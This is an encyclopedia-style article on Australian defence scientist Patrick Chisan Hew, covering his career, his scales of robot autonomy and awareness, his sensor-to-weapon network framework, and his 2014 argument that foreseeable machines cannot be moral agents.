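# Patrick Chisan Hew: Australian defence scientist and writer on autonomy and moral agency

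## Training and career in Australian defence science

Patrick Chisan Hew is an Australian defence scientist who advises his country's armed forces on robots, sensors and networks. He has also written two papers on moral responsibility for the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2014) argues that no machine we can yet foresee building could deserve praise or blame, so humans keep all the responsibility for what it does. *Preserving a combat commander’s moral agency* (2016) argues that a badly designed command system can leave a human commander unable to carry responsibility either. Taken together, the two arguments imply that there may be mistakes for which neither the machine nor the person using it can answer. Many philosophers have written about whether machines can be responsible. Hew came to the problem through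 his work on which equipment a military should buy and how people would fight with it, and he asks questions an engineer could check against a design, such as who supplied the machine's rules and whether the commander can find out if the radar is working.

From 2000 until at least 2017, Hew worked for the Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO), the part of Australia's Department of Defence that gave it scientific and technical support. DSTO changed its name to the Defence Science and Technology Group (DST Group) on 1 July 2015. It has about 2,300 staff and is Australia's second-largest government-funded science organisation, after the civilian research agency CSIRO. Its listed fields include autonomous systems, electronic warfare and human science, and Hew's work touches on all three.

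### Education and posts

Hew earned his doctorate at the University of Western Australia, and his author notes describe its subject in two ways. *The Generation of Situational Awareness within Autonomous Systems* (2006), a DSTO report on robots, gives the subject as mathematics and intelligent information processing systems. The Australian Army Research Centre's undated profile page, *Patrick Hew*, uses the same wording. *Engineering in the Network Dimension to Enhance the Human Dimension* (2009), a systems engineering paper, lists a PhD in robotics, dated 1999. *The Blind Spot in Robot-Enabled Warfare*, an article from about 2010 for the *Australian Army Journal*, also gives the subject as robotics.

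The two descriptions are probably compatible. The university had a Centre for Intelligent Information Processing Systems, which its *Annual Report 2002* (2003) describes as a group founded in 1991 inside the electrical engineering department, with members from engineering, science, mathematics and medicine. Its subjects included mobile robots, neural networks and image processing. A student who worked on robots there under a mathematician could fairly use either description. This is a guess from the centre's name and membership, since none of Hew's author notes gives his thesis title or supervisor. DSTO, his future employer, supplied $110,000 of the centre's grants and contracts in the five years up to the 2002 report.

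He joined DSTO in 2000. According to the 2006 note, his first work supported Headquarters Australian Theatre, which then ran the defence force's operations, and the surveillance of the northern approaches by Northern Command and Coastwatch, the civilian coastal patrol service. He analysed maritime surveillance operations and developed ideas for tools to help commanders. Much of maritime surveillance involves identifying unknown contacts on a display, and the 2016 paper centres on a warship crew who misidentified one. It is not known whether his early work gave him the idea for the paper.

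In 2002 Hew moved to policy work in Canberra, joining the DSTO team inside Australian Defence Headquarters. The team advised on capability development (deciding what the force should be able to do and what to buy to make that possible), force structure, and how future technology would affect both. He worked on future technology for AIR7000, the project to replace the air force's maritime patrol aircraft, and on a study of the strategic environment. He also led or conducted the 2005 study of the amphibious task group, the ships and aircraft that put a land force ashore and protect it on the way. He published that study in 2006 with D. Byrne and J. Bell.

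During 2006 he held a staff posting in Capability Development Group, in a directorate that started the department's investments in major equipment. The 2009 paper shows what an analyst contributes at that stage. Australian Defence buys its ships, aircraft and networks based on a "concept", an account of how a set of systems will work together to achieve something. Hew criticises the common practice of fielding equipment quickly and letting its users discover the good combinations, because this gives up the chance to shape the design. Soldiers may then run into problems in combat that someone could have predicted beforehand. In both of his ethics papers, he likewise looks for problems in a machine's design before anyone uses it.

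By about 2010 Hew was a Lead Systems Scientist, and his work had begun to involve ethics. The *Blind Spot* article records an invitation to join a panel on the ethics of armed unmanned systems at that year's conference of the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, the trade body for drones and robots. It also recommends ethics training as part of designing a robot-equipped force, because a weapon can now act far from the soldier who deployed it, and long afterwards. He had therefore been considering the ethics of armed robots for at least four years before the 2014 paper.

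Hew has not published an explanation of why he took up moral philosophy. The closest he comes is in *Robot-enabled warfare*, an undated post for the Australian Army Research Centre, where he describes helping the army and the wider defence force think about robotics. In a sidebar, he summarises his 2014 argument that responsibility for a robot lies entirely with the humans who deploy, operate and build it. He ends the sidebar by calling on designers of robot command systems to make it possible for those humans to carry out their responsibilities. This is close to the subject of his 2016 paper, so he may have first concluded that a human must answer for the machine and then asked whether the human is in a position to. A smaller link between his engineering and ethics work is that he thanks John O'Neill for comments in both the 2009 engineering paper and the 2016 ethics paper. In both ethics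 papers, he states that the opinions are his own and do not necessarily represent those of the Department of Defence.

His latest known post is senior research scientist at DST Group, according to his Army Research Centre profile, which must date from after July 2015 because it uses the name DST Group. The profile adds integrated air and missile defence, electronic warfare and submarine operations to his areas of analysis, and lists robotics and automation as a continuing interest. The last firm date for his affiliation is 18 September 2017, on the open-access version of the 2016 paper.

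### Situation awareness

The 2009 paper starts from a model of situation awareness by Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with complex equipment. The 2016 paper reaches its conclusions by another route, then notes that they agree with the model. Endsley set out the model in 1995 in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. It divides situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, into three levels.

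- Level 1 is perception: noticing the relevant things and their properties.
- Level 2 is comprehension: putting those things together and understanding what they mean for the task in hand.
- Level 3 is projection: working out what will happen next.

At Level 1, an operator watching the sky from a ship sees an aircraft climbing at a certain range and height. At Level 2, the operator connects this with the airport it left and its route, and understands that it is an airliner. At Level 3, the operator expects it to keep climbing and pass overhead. Each level depends on the one below, so an error in the height reading can cause errors at the later levels. An operator can also have every reading right and still mistake the airliner for a bomber.

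The model also separates awareness from decision, since a commander can understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and be lucky. The separation lets designers work on improving awareness separately from the decision itself. Hew takes up Endsley's complaint of a "huge gap" between the mass of data that systems produce and what people can find in it and use. In 2009 he proposed that machines do more of the collecting and combining, leaving people free to decide.

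Hew uses the levels more loosely than Endsley does. In the 2009 paper he matches them roughly to three kinds of data on a military network: raw sensor data to Level 1, an object's position and speed to Level 2, and its intent, such as friendly or hostile, to Level 3. Endsley would put position and speed at Level 1, among the things a person perceives, and working out that an aircraft is hostile is primarily comprehension (Level 2) rather than projection (Level 3). Hew makes the same upward shift in the 2016 paper, where he wants commanders to handle information "at the level of meaning" and identifies this with Level 3, although meaning already enters Endsley's model at Level 2. This does not greatly weaken his argument, but a reader who takes "Level 3" literally will think he is asking for prediction when he is mostly asking for understanding.

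In the 2006 robot report, the phrase has yet another meaning. A machine's awareness is how much information about its surroundings it uses, and its "situation" is mainly how serious the consequences of its actions would be. A machine can therefore score highly on that scale without comprehending anything.

### Moral agents

In the 2014 paper, Hew defines an agent as anything that can act in the world. A moral agent is one that can deserve praise for what it does, and Hew uses "praise" to cover blame as well. He takes this definition from what the philosopher Kenneth Himma called the standard view of moral agency. He wants a definition that is precise enough to argue with and that moral philosophers already use, and he says he is not claiming the standard view is correct.

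Moral agency is narrower than responsibility in the ordinary sense. A storm is responsible for a flood if it caused it, but nobody thinks the storm behaved badly. Small children act on purpose, but we do not treat them as full moral agents. Good conduct is not enough either. A machine that always did the right thing might deserve no credit for it, just as a reliable thermostat deserves none for keeping a room comfortable. Whether something is a moral agent is also a separate question from whether we can wrong it, which is the usual question about animals.

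Himma argued that a machine would have to be conscious to deserve praise or blame. Because consciousness is hard to define and harder to test for, Hew looks instead at where an agent's behaviour comes from. At his reviewers' request, he connected this with Aristotle, who held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people earn praise and blame for voluntary acts. An act can fail to be voluntary because of compulsion, as when the wind carries a man off and he contributes nothing to the movement, or because of ignorance. Aristotle did not excuse all ignorance. A drunk man may not know what he is doing, but he could have stayed sober. The 2014 paper draws only on compulsion, while the 2016 paper draws on both compulsion and ignorance.

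Hew says that an agent is a moral agent if it is worthy of praise for having performed an action. This wording creates a difficulty because, read strictly, it means that a person can gain or lose moral agency from one act to the next. The more usual view treats moral agency as a lasting capacity, so a sane adult remains a moral agent while someone else deceives her, and we excuse what she did under the deception. The two readings give much the same result for machines, because Hew thinks that a mousetrap never deserves praise for anything. But a commander who makes a decision with faulty instruments is not a moral agent for that decision on the strict reading, whereas on the usual reading he is still a moral agent and has a good excuse.

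### Two meanings of "autonomy"

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works without referring back to a human. In the 2006 report, Hew measured autonomy as the time between one reference to a human and the next, regardless of how clever the machine is. A word processor's find-and-replace command that asks for confirmation at each change has an autonomy of under five seconds. A Mars rover averages more than twenty minutes, because a signal takes that long to travel between the planets and back. A land mine has infinite autonomy, because it needs no further human input once a soldier has armed it. A Predator drone that a pilot flies by remote control has zero autonomy.

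The 2014 paper uses a simpler engineering idea, the intelligent agent, from a standard artificial intelligence textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. An intelligent agent is anything that can close a loop from sensors to effectors (the parts that act on the world) without human intervention. Hew's examples include thermostats, cruise controls, the valve that refills a toilet tank and the mousetrap. He admits that this is a very low bar for "intelligent" but keeps the word because it is the accepted jargon.

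Moral philosophers use "autonomous" differently. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, an agent is autonomous if it can impose the moral law on itself, so that the rules it obeys are its own. A mousetrap cannot do this. As Hew puts it, "The same word labels different concepts". This can lead people to argue, invalidly, that an autonomous weapon is responsible for its actions because autonomous agents are responsible for theirs. Both premises are reasonable on their own, but the claim that the weapon is autonomous uses the engineer's meaning, while the claim that autonomous agents are responsible uses the philosopher's.

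Hew had drawn this distinction about four years before the 2014 paper, in the *Blind Spot* article. He grades robots there by the time between human interventions, from zero to infinity, and adds a class "beyond infinity" for robots that supervise themselves. Such a robot would have to inspect and rewrite its own programs, and he knew of no working examples outside fiction. The class is separate because leaving a robot alone for longer, even forever, does not make it the author of its own rules.

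Being the "author of its own rules" is still less than Kant required. A machine that rewrote itself to steal efficiently would be setting its own rules, but it would hardly be giving itself the moral law. This weaker standard is enough for Hew because he uses it only to rule machines out. If a machine cannot set any rules for itself, it cannot set itself moral ones. A machine that wrote its own rules would pass his test but might still be far from deserving praise or blame.

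## Defence studies of robots and situation awareness, 2006 to 2012

### Three scales for a robot

In July 2006 DSTO published a study of robots that Hew had written for Australia's Director Future Warfighting. Hew began by asking how much better an existing robot would be if it were upgraded with future technology, and he concluded that the question is meaningless. Armed forces had found very simple robots useful, but in 2006 they were holding back far more sophisticated ones. One volume gives his conclusions, and a companion technical report, DSTO-TR-1896, contains the supporting analysis.

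Hew replaced the question with his three scales: autonomy (time between references to a human), awareness (information used) and situation (severity of consequences). On the awareness scale, a land mine scores 1 bit because its pressure pad is either pressed or not. The V-1 flying bomb of the Second World War used a few bytes for a compass bearing and a count of the turns of a small propeller, which measured how far it had flown. Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system, combines radar tracks from a group of ships and uses megabytes. An air-launched missile that matches an infrared image against a stored model of its target uses gigabytes. Hew gives no unit for situation because it depends on which failures a society will accept.

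For Hew, the important question is whether a machine has "sufficient awareness to be sufficiently autonomous for the situation at hand". His main example compares the land mine with Aegis in "Auto Special", a mode in which the system fires without human approval.

| System | Autonomy | Awareness | Situation | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Unlimited, once armed | 1 bit | 1917, open warfare in open country | Yes |
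| Land mine | Unlimited, once armed | 1 bit | After 1997, forces of states that signed the Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines | No |
| Aegis in Auto Special | Unlimited | Megabytes | 1984, open ocean, mass raids by Soviet bombers | Yes, though untried in combat |
| Aegis in Auto Special | Unlimited | Megabytes | 2004, coastal waters with civilian aircraft overhead | No |

The machine is the same within each pair but the answer changes, so the change must come from the situation. The table also shows why a purely technical ranking fails, since Aegis uses millions of times more information than a mine, but the mine of 1917 passes and the Aegis of 2004 does not.

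Hew's verdict on Aegis is sensible, but his example is not well suited to it. He cites the *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an airliner in 1988, but the captain, rather than Auto Special, authorised that shot. The US Army's Patriot air defence system is a more relevant example. It shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The American think tank CNAS (2017) calls Patriot highly automated but attributes the two incidents to a mixture of human and machine failures, so even this case does not isolate the machine's role.

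Others at Hew's organisation later took similar positions. Wheeler (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy*, drew on a five-year programme with the University of South Australia and argued that a machine's autonomy depends on the task, the environment and the constraints people impose, as well as on the machine itself. Pilling's broad DSTO review, *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, suggested that the laws of war and the way people work with computers might limit automation more than technical problems do.

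The awareness scale is the weakest of the three because it measures only how many bytes of information a machine uses, and much of that information can be the wrong kind. The missile with its gigabytes ranks above Aegis, but nearly all of the information it uses concerns a single target. An Australian Army paper by Jagarlamudi, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Current and Future Challenges in Augmenting Situational Awareness for Remote Autonomous Systems*, fills much of this gap by grading information on qualities such as timeliness, accuracy, completeness and resolution. In one example, a drone uses GPS positions to choose which ground troops to call on. If the positions are old, the drone may choose a unit far from where the mission needs it, and more data of the same age would not help.

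The 2026 paper has no equivalent of Hew's third scale. It defines situation awareness as a system's ability to perceive and understand its environment, but the definition does not include what the system will do with that understanding. The paper addresses consequences only through examples, such as a drone that reports a civilian vehicle to an artillery unit as hostile. The same mistake would hardly matter in a traffic survey. A planner would do better to use Hew's question and the Army paper's measures.

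### Mines, guns and treaties

Hew thought that planners could learn how to use armed robots from weapons they already had. He asks the reader to imagine a person who listens to an acoustic sensor that detects gunshots and operates a rifle by remote control. With only the sensor to go on, this person is fighting an enemy they cannot see, like a pilot firing a missile at a dot on a radar screen. Familiar orders and rules of engagement determine whether they may shoot. If the person is removed and the sensor is wired to the rifle, the detection of a gunshot aims and fires the weapon. Hew says that this gun is functionally a land mine, only more aware, since both connect a sensor to a lethal effect without a human decision.

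Hew treats "indiscriminate" as just a point on the awareness scale, which is his answer to the possible objection that mines are indiscriminate and a clever gun would not be. Because automatic firing is nothing new, the challenge for such a gun is telling targets apart.

The comparison between the gun and the anti-personnel mine describes the mechanism correctly, and it is a useful reminder that automatic killing didn't begin with computers. It doesn't settle whether to build the gun. Many states had banned the anti-personnel mine by 2006, so a reader could accept the comparison and conclude that they should ban the gun as well. Discrimination also depends on the kind of information available, not just the amount. Excellent microphones might locate a shot to the nearest metre without revealing whether a sniper, a friendly soldier or a farmer scaring birds had fired it. The 2014 ethics paper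 similarly uses a mousetrap, a crude device, to make an advanced one seem less glamorous.

Two other comparisons in the study point towards the ethics papers. Hew writes that for humans, fighting beyond visual range is different in kind from fighting an enemy in view, because a person has to turn the output of machine sensors into an understanding of what is there. A robot doesn't have this problem because all its input is sensor data. The 2016 paper is about the human side of this contrast. Hew also compares deploying a robot with "mission command", the practice of giving subordinates a goal and leaving the method to them, and judges the decision to deploy a robot at least as hard. He leaves out a difference that his later work depends on, which is that a subordinate who abuses this freedom can face a court martial and a robot cannot.

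The study ends with arms control. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 requires an unanchored naval mine to become harmless within an hour of its owner losing control of it, and an anchored one as soon as it breaks loose. The Ottawa Convention bans any mine that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person will set off. Hew argues that the Hague approach will last longer because it limits the consequences of a mine going wrong, while the Ottawa approach restricts autonomy and so could forbid a future weapon that was much better at sparing civilians.

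His argument has some merit, but the Ottawa rule has a practical advantage that he does not discuss. An inspector needs to know only what sets a mine off, whereas the Hague rule depends on a safety device working, perhaps years later, in a mine nobody is watching. The Ottawa ban is also narrower than he suggests. It defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground, so his automatic rifle would fall outside it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention. That fits his prediction about which treaty would last but not his reason for it, because these states feared Russia and wanted the option of using ordinary mines.

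### How the forecasts turned out

Hew expected robots to struggle to map complicated places such as cities. A robot in unfamiliar surroundings needs a map to work out its location, but needs its location to draw the map. Small errors in each movement add up. When the robot reaches a corridor that looks like an earlier one, it has to decide whether it is the same one, and the possible combinations of these decisions multiply as it travels.

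Hew thought that the sensors were already good enough, and Australian work from the same year supports him. Sheh, Kadous and Sammut (2006), in *On building 3D maps using a Range Camera*, used a commercial camera to generate dense three-dimensional points around a mobile robot. The difficulty was combining such measurements as the robot moved. Because the combinations multiply, Hew wrote, the problem "will not be solved by ongoing advances in conventional computing". DNA or quantum computers might make it solvable, or designers might find shortcuts.

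The shortcuts were enough for robots to build maps as they explore, on ordinary processors, using a family of methods called simultaneous localisation and mapping. The programs avoid the explosion of combinations by keeping only the most likely few, or by correcting the whole path when the robot recognises a place it has visited. An undated company page, BAE Systems' *Data fusion drives autonomous understanding*, describes the technique as common to many autonomous systems. The Australian firm Emesent (2020) sent a fleet of air and ground robots to map a hazardous area and look for survivors at a Royal Australian Navy event, and Jagarlamudi and colleagues list an Australian drone, Hovermap, that finds its own way without GPS. Driverless taxis also run on conventional computers, though many rely on maps their operators made beforehand, one of the simplifications Hew recommended. He was right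 that faster chips alone would not solve the problem, but it did not have to wait for exotic hardware, as he thought it might.

A map of shapes does not identify the objects it shows. An engineer quoted by BAE Systems says that a vehicle needs to know whether it can drive through the bush in front of it. Jagarlamudi and colleagues conclude that the robots in current wars lack fully functional situation awareness and rely heavily on operators or preset instructions. They reviewed publications only up to 2024, so the robots' situation awareness may have improved since.

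Hew was more cautious about machines that learn to recognise targets from examples, and declined to say when they would succeed because researchers were still looking for a method that worked. They found one in neural networks, again without quantum computers. His forecast about who would own robots has held up best. He expected cheap civilian technology to put robots in the hands of many more forces, spreading the danger at the level of battles and skirmishes. Jagarlamudi and colleagues describe Ukrainian forces fitting explosives to racing and film-making drones, and both sides in Sudan's war using drones.

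### Five levels from sensor to weapon

In the 2009 paper, Hew moved from single robots to the networks that join people and machines. The Australian Defence Force's roadmap for networked warfare had a "Network Dimension" of data links and a "Human Dimension" of people sharing what they know. Hew warned that the two might not reinforce each other as the roadmap described. For example, the roadmap could require a data link on a ship without specifying which messages it would carry, and the crew would then have to compensate manually for whatever the link didn't carry.

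His framework follows data from the sensor to the weapon through five levels.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sense, or data | Measurements of the physical world | A digital image |
| Information | Parameters that pick out an object | An aircraft's track number, location, heading and speed |
| Knowledge | The object's intent | "Friendly" or "hostile" |
| Decision | A direction to act | An order to launch a missile |
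| Action | An effect on the physical world | Firing the missile |

Hew says that turning data into information and then into knowledge compresses it, and that this compression is almost certainly "lossy", meaning that nobody can recover the original from the result. A radar that reports an aircraft as a track discards everything except the track's few numbers. Someone else might have needed the discarded data, and in the worst case the force fails to find the enemy. He therefore wants networks to carry data at the lower levels too, so that the loss comes as late as possible.

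The claim holds for the step from data to information, but less clearly for the step to knowledge. Labelling an aircraft "hostile" discards detail, but it also draws on information that was never in the radar data, such as airline timetables or the events of the past week. A label can therefore be wrong because of bad background knowledge, even when no data has been lost. Sending more raw data also risks worsening the problem Hew set out to solve, that people already receive more than they can use. His answer is to leave the raw data to machines and build a "ladder" of links, one at each level, so that people can work near the top.

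He draws all this on a chart with the five levels up the side and distance from the defended point along the bottom. A good design has an unbroken chain from sensor to weapon, and its sensors reach at least as far as its weapons. His main example, an Australian air warfare destroyer, fails the second condition. Its missiles might reach more than 350 km, but the Earth's curvature hides low-flying targets from its radar beyond about 30 km. A Wedgetail radar aircraft flying at 6,000 m could detect targets out to about 230 km, but it carries no weapon with that reach.

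Both horizon figures look too small, because Hew's formula appears to be missing a factor of 2. The line of sight from an antenna touches the Earth at the horizon and forms a right-angled triangle, with the Earth's radius R as one side and R plus the antenna's height h as the longest side. By Pythagoras the distance d satisfies d² = (R + h)² − R², which is almost exactly 2Rh. Engineers multiply R by 4/3 to allow for the way the atmosphere bends radio waves, giving

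d ≈ √(2 × 4/3 × R × h).

Hew's version of the formula omits the factor of 2. With R = 6,378 km, the usual formula gives a radar horizon of about 41 km for his ship's antenna at 100 m and about 319 km for the aircraft. The correction helps his argument, because the ship's radar still covers only a small part of its missile's range, while an aircraft overhead could cover most of it if its radar were powerful enough.

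The simplest way to link the two crews is by voice, with the aircraft's crew describing what they see and recommending a shot. This works at the levels of knowledge and decision. Link 16, a military data link, adds the information level by showing each crew's tracks on the other's display. The most ambitious option is the Cooperative Engagement Capability, an American system that combines the two radars' returns pulse by pulse. This can help find targets at the edge of the ship's horizon, because a faint return that one radar would have discarded may indicate a target when combined with a return from the other.

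A later journal article, *Structured, Graphical Analysis of C2 Teams and their Technologies* (Hew, 2011), compares the rates at which information is shared by voice and electronically ("C2" is command and control). A person can read out one position every 20 to 30 seconds, or two or three a minute. One modern data link carries about a hundred positions every 5 to 15 seconds, or 400 to 1,200 a minute. Ships and aircraft exchange radar measurements every few thousandths of a second. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second would travel 6 to 9 km between spoken reports.

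Hew first drew these charts for the 2005 amphibious study. He reports that they led to ideas about what the aircraft would need before the ship's crew could confidently fire based on the aircraft's information. This is close to the 2016 question of when a commander can rely on a distant sensor, though in 2009 he treats it as a matter of choosing equipment.

His other example concerns a frigate whose gun reaches 23 km but whose crew may see only 5 km. A soldier ashore can correct the fire by radio ("Drop 200"), or a drone can send video. If the soldier and crew both see the video, they can mark it up together and direct fire away from inhabited areas. Hew calls such a shared picture a "mediating artefact", something a team uses to understand a situation together. Air defence crews after the Second World War used grease pencils on plexiglass for the same purpose.

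### Charts of who knows what

The five levels show how far data has travelled. Hew meant his next method to show who has it, as clearly as a circuit diagram shows an electronic system. In the 2011 article he models every person and machine with the same kind of block, which has one store for data, one for tracks and one for planned actions. A data entry records what a sensor measured, where and when. A track entry gives a property that an object has, or will have, over a period. Blocks can publish data to each other, share tracks or direct actions. The method is built on a standard modelling tool, the timed coloured Petri net, in which tokens move between stores according to rules that take time to run. An analyst can use it to see who talks to whom and to estimate how much a team can handle.

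Hew matches the block to Endsley's levels more closely than he had in 2009. Opening a track counts as perception, filling in its present and past properties as comprehension, and filling in its future as projection. He now places "hostile" under comprehension, which makes it odder that the 2016 paper returns it to Level 3, projection. The 2011 article also uses the concept of an intelligent agent, which Hew used again in 2014 to ask whether anything in the loop deserved praise. He allows the agent's parts to be mechanical, electronic or biological, so he can draw a soldier and a radar with the same symbol.

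Hew and two DSTO colleagues presented the charts to systems engineers in Rome in *Graphical Representation of Situation Awareness in Joint Cognitive Systems* (Hew, Byrne and O'Neill, 2012). They asked where a team of people and machines holds its awareness and where it loses it, and drew four patterns from earlier research. One agent may hold all the awareness, or several may track the same objects. A shared display or database may hold more than any member could. Or members may see the same objects differently, in ways that fit together. The thickness of a line shows how fast or how often something passes along it, and a number shows how many items a store can hold, so a chart can distinguish a headquarters that keeps 500 tracks from a patrol that keeps five. An agent that only relays a message gets a full symbol if it keeps a copy and a line if it does not.

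Their case study is field artillery, whose crews usually cannot see what they are shooting at. In the basic chart, a forward team calls for fire by voice over the radio. The next chart adds a digital battle management system that carries the request. The last adds a radar that locates enemy guns, and a targeting officer who can study the enemy's positions and actions in near real time. It clearly shows that this new job depends on the digital store in the middle. Hew and colleagues present these as design options and give no measurements of whether real gunners did better.

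Their sample track is a civilian Boeing 737 at 12,000 feet near Perth, marked as neutral. A chart could show that this record had reached a ship's display, but not whether "neutral" was correct or whether the captain had taken it in. The 2011 format allows an entry to include its error limits or the confidence placed in it, but requires neither. Without that information, a wrong identity could pass from screen to screen even if every link on the chart worked.

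## The 2014 argument that machines cannot yet be moral agents

*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* builds its argument on the example of a mousetrap, which senses pressure on its trigger and snaps shut with nobody present. Engineers would call the trap an intelligent agent of the simplest kind, but nobody praises it for catching a mouse. Hew describes the trap as following a rule to monitor the pressure and release if it passes a threshold. The people who designed, built, placed and armed the trap supplied the whole rule, so he assigns all of the responsibility to them and none to the trap. He adds that anyone who disagreed would have to accept that any intelligent agent could deserve praise, because none is simpler than a mousetrap.

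The mousetrap resembles the land mine in Hew's 2006 robot study, which also acts when something presses on it. Hew never says that one example led to the other, so the link is an inference. In the 2014 paper, he does cite a remark about land mines by Thomas Hellström, who writes on military robots. Hellström had noticed that a mine seems to act "on its own" when it goes off, yet explodes only because of its maker's agenda. For Hew, the puzzle disappears once we separate intelligent agents from moral agents, since a mine is plainly an intelligent agent but not a moral one.

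### The criterion

To get from the mousetrap to machines in general, Hew traces where a system's rules came from. Call the system S. Call anything that supplied S with its rules S′, anything that supplied S′ with its rules S″, and so on, with S⁽ⁿ⁾ standing for a supplier n steps back. A system can have several suppliers, each with several of its own, so tracing them back produces many chains of the form

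S, S′, S″, …, S⁽ⁿ⁾, S⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, …

S is not a moral agent if every one of these chains has a finite n for which S⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ is a human (or several humans) outside the systems S to S⁽ⁿ⁾. For the mousetrap, n is 0 because its immediate suppliers are people. Hew adds "outside" to deal with systems that contain people. A person who lies in wait for the mouse does the same job as the trap, but may deserve praise if the idea was their own, and perhaps not if someone forced them.

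The criterion can only rule systems out. A system with even one chain that never reaches an outside human meets one necessary condition for being a moral agent, but may still not be one. Hew does not try to say what would be sufficient, which he thinks may be the central question of moral philosophy.

### Machines that learn

The argument applies even to machine learning, where a trained system follows rules that nobody wrote. In the case of a spam filter, S is the current filter, with its own rules about which combinations of words suggest junk mail. S′ is the learning program, which adjusted those rules whenever a user marked a message but did not itself change. S″ is the programmer who wrote the learning program. The programmer is a human outside the chain, so n is 1 and the filter is not a moral agent. Chains that run through the users reach a human even sooner.

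Hew does not discuss a difficulty raised by machines that learn from experience. A robot that learns to walk on sand owes some of its rules to the sand. If the sand counts as a supplier of rules, one chain of suppliers never reaches a human, and Hew's argument fails for that robot. To avoid this, Hew has to count only the learning program as a supplier and treat experience as material the program works on. That is a fair reading of what he says about machine learning, though he does not defend it.

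He goes through six other technologies in the same way and finds a human contribution at the bottom of each.

| Technology | What the machine produces or changes | What a person supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating programs | An exact copy of the program | The whole program |
| Self-modifying code | Its own instructions, as it runs | The section that makes the changes |
| Self-regulating and meta-adaptive systems | Its behaviour, and the way it adapts that behaviour | The logic that governs changes in the adapting |
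| Self-organising systems, such as a computer that configures a newly plugged-in device | Its own set-up | The algorithm that chooses the driver |
| Evolutionary computing | A population of candidate solutions | The mechanisms for growing and culling the population |
| Hypercomputation (computing functions that no ordinary computer can) | The results | The rules of computation |

Hew's closest precedent is a 2008 paper by Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf. They pictured a machine as a table that gives its next state for each situation. They argued that a machine with a fixed table is not a moral agent, and that the designer of a machine that can alter its table keeps some of the responsibility. Hew extends this by splitting the second machine into S, whose table changes, and S′, the part that changes it. The table for S′ is fixed, so by their rule S′ is not a moral agent, and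 Hew concludes that the whole machine isn't either.

Making a machine more sophisticated therefore does not by itself bring it closer to supplying its own rules. Hew finds the opposite assumption in Human Rights Watch's 2012 report on killer robots.

### The loop

Hew allows one promising way for a machine to escape this argument. Two programs, A and B, could each rewrite the other, including the parts that do the rewriting. Tracing the origin of A's rules would then lead from A to B, back to A, and so on without end. Another chain would still end with the programmer who first wrote A, but the criterion applies only when every chain ends with an outside human. Hew says such a system is beyond foreseeable technology but does not call it impossible.

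Hew thought neural networks might offer a path to moral agency. A network consists of simple units that pass signals to each other over weighted connections, and the states of some units could define the rules that others use. The network as a whole might then supply its own rules. But he said it would no longer count as doing so if people set the states and weights by training it.

Hew does not say how much rewriting would be enough, and this weakens his argument. Under a literal reading of his formal criterion, two short scripts that overwrite each other's code would form a loop, and a student could have written them in 2014. He must have meant something more demanding. He cites Alan Turing's suggestion in a 1947 lecture of a machine that alters its instructions out of all recognition, and in his conclusion he tells ethicists to watch for changes that "erase the rules and mechanisms that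 were originally supplied". However, erasure is a matter of degree, which the formal criterion does not account for.

### Who answers for the machine

Hew claims that the machine carries no responsibility and that humans retain all of it. His criterion supports only the first claim. The second rests on what he calls a "proposed procedure", which assigns responsibility for a machine to the humans at the ends of its chains once the criterion has ruled the machine out. He gives no general argument that someone must be responsible. When a branch that looked sound falls on a car, for example, the tree is not to blame, and quite possibly no person is either.

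The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued in 2004 that learning machines leave a "responsibility gap", in which it would be unjust to blame the humans and strange to blame the machine. Matthias says that we need machines whose behaviour we cannot fully predict. Hew agrees, but assigns responsibility to the people who choose to build or use them. Matthias suggests that society as a whole makes that choice. Hew replies that individuals make it, even when they are following others, and that anyone who forces the choice on them is responsible for it. Matthias also points to growing "layers of obscurity" between maker and machine. Hew thinks these matter a great deal for dividing responsibility among the people involved, but do not justify giving the machine a share. He treats machines that go on learning after they leave the factory as one more kind of unpredictable machine, because the rules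 by which they learn stay fixed.

These replies work well against blaming the machine, but they do less to show that blaming the humans is fair. Someone who recklessly sets an unpredictable machine loose has made a choice and should answer for what follows. But a hospital might test a diagnostic program thoroughly, have good reason to trust it, and still lose a patient to an error nobody could have foreseen. The hospital is answerable for its decision to use the program, but that decision was reasonable, and it is much harder to say that its doctors deserve blame for the death. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, point out that the traditional conditions of responsibility are control and knowledge, and that the designers, owners and users of learning machines seem to lack both. Hew's procedure does not take into account what the humans knew.

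Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had suggested filling the responsibility gap by having a person of high standing accept a "blank cheque" for whatever the robot does, in return for social prestige. Hew doesn't contest the proposal, but it fits badly with his own position, because nobody would need to volunteer for a responsibility that humans already held in full.

One of the journal's reviewers asked whether responsibility might dwindle if a human built a machine that built another machine, and so on for a huge number of generations. Hew replies by supposing that the final product is a mousetrap. Each machine could be a simple assembler following a fixed algorithm, so none deserves praise or blame, and the finished trap is the same as any other. If responsibility ran out after some number of generations, a person could escape blame for a mousetrap by having it made through a long enough chain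 of machines.

He then considers a builder who cannot predict the final product. Suppose you switch on a sealed machine and it builds something unexpected. You chose to use it, so you are responsible. Now someone opens the casing and shows you that a thousand generations of machines had been built inside. If responsibility shrank with each generation, looking inside would make you less responsible. Hew admits that this is "unsatisfactory" rather than a contradiction. His examples show that the number of generations makes no difference. The sealed machine adds nothing to the hospital example on the separate question of whether the builder could have foreseen the result.

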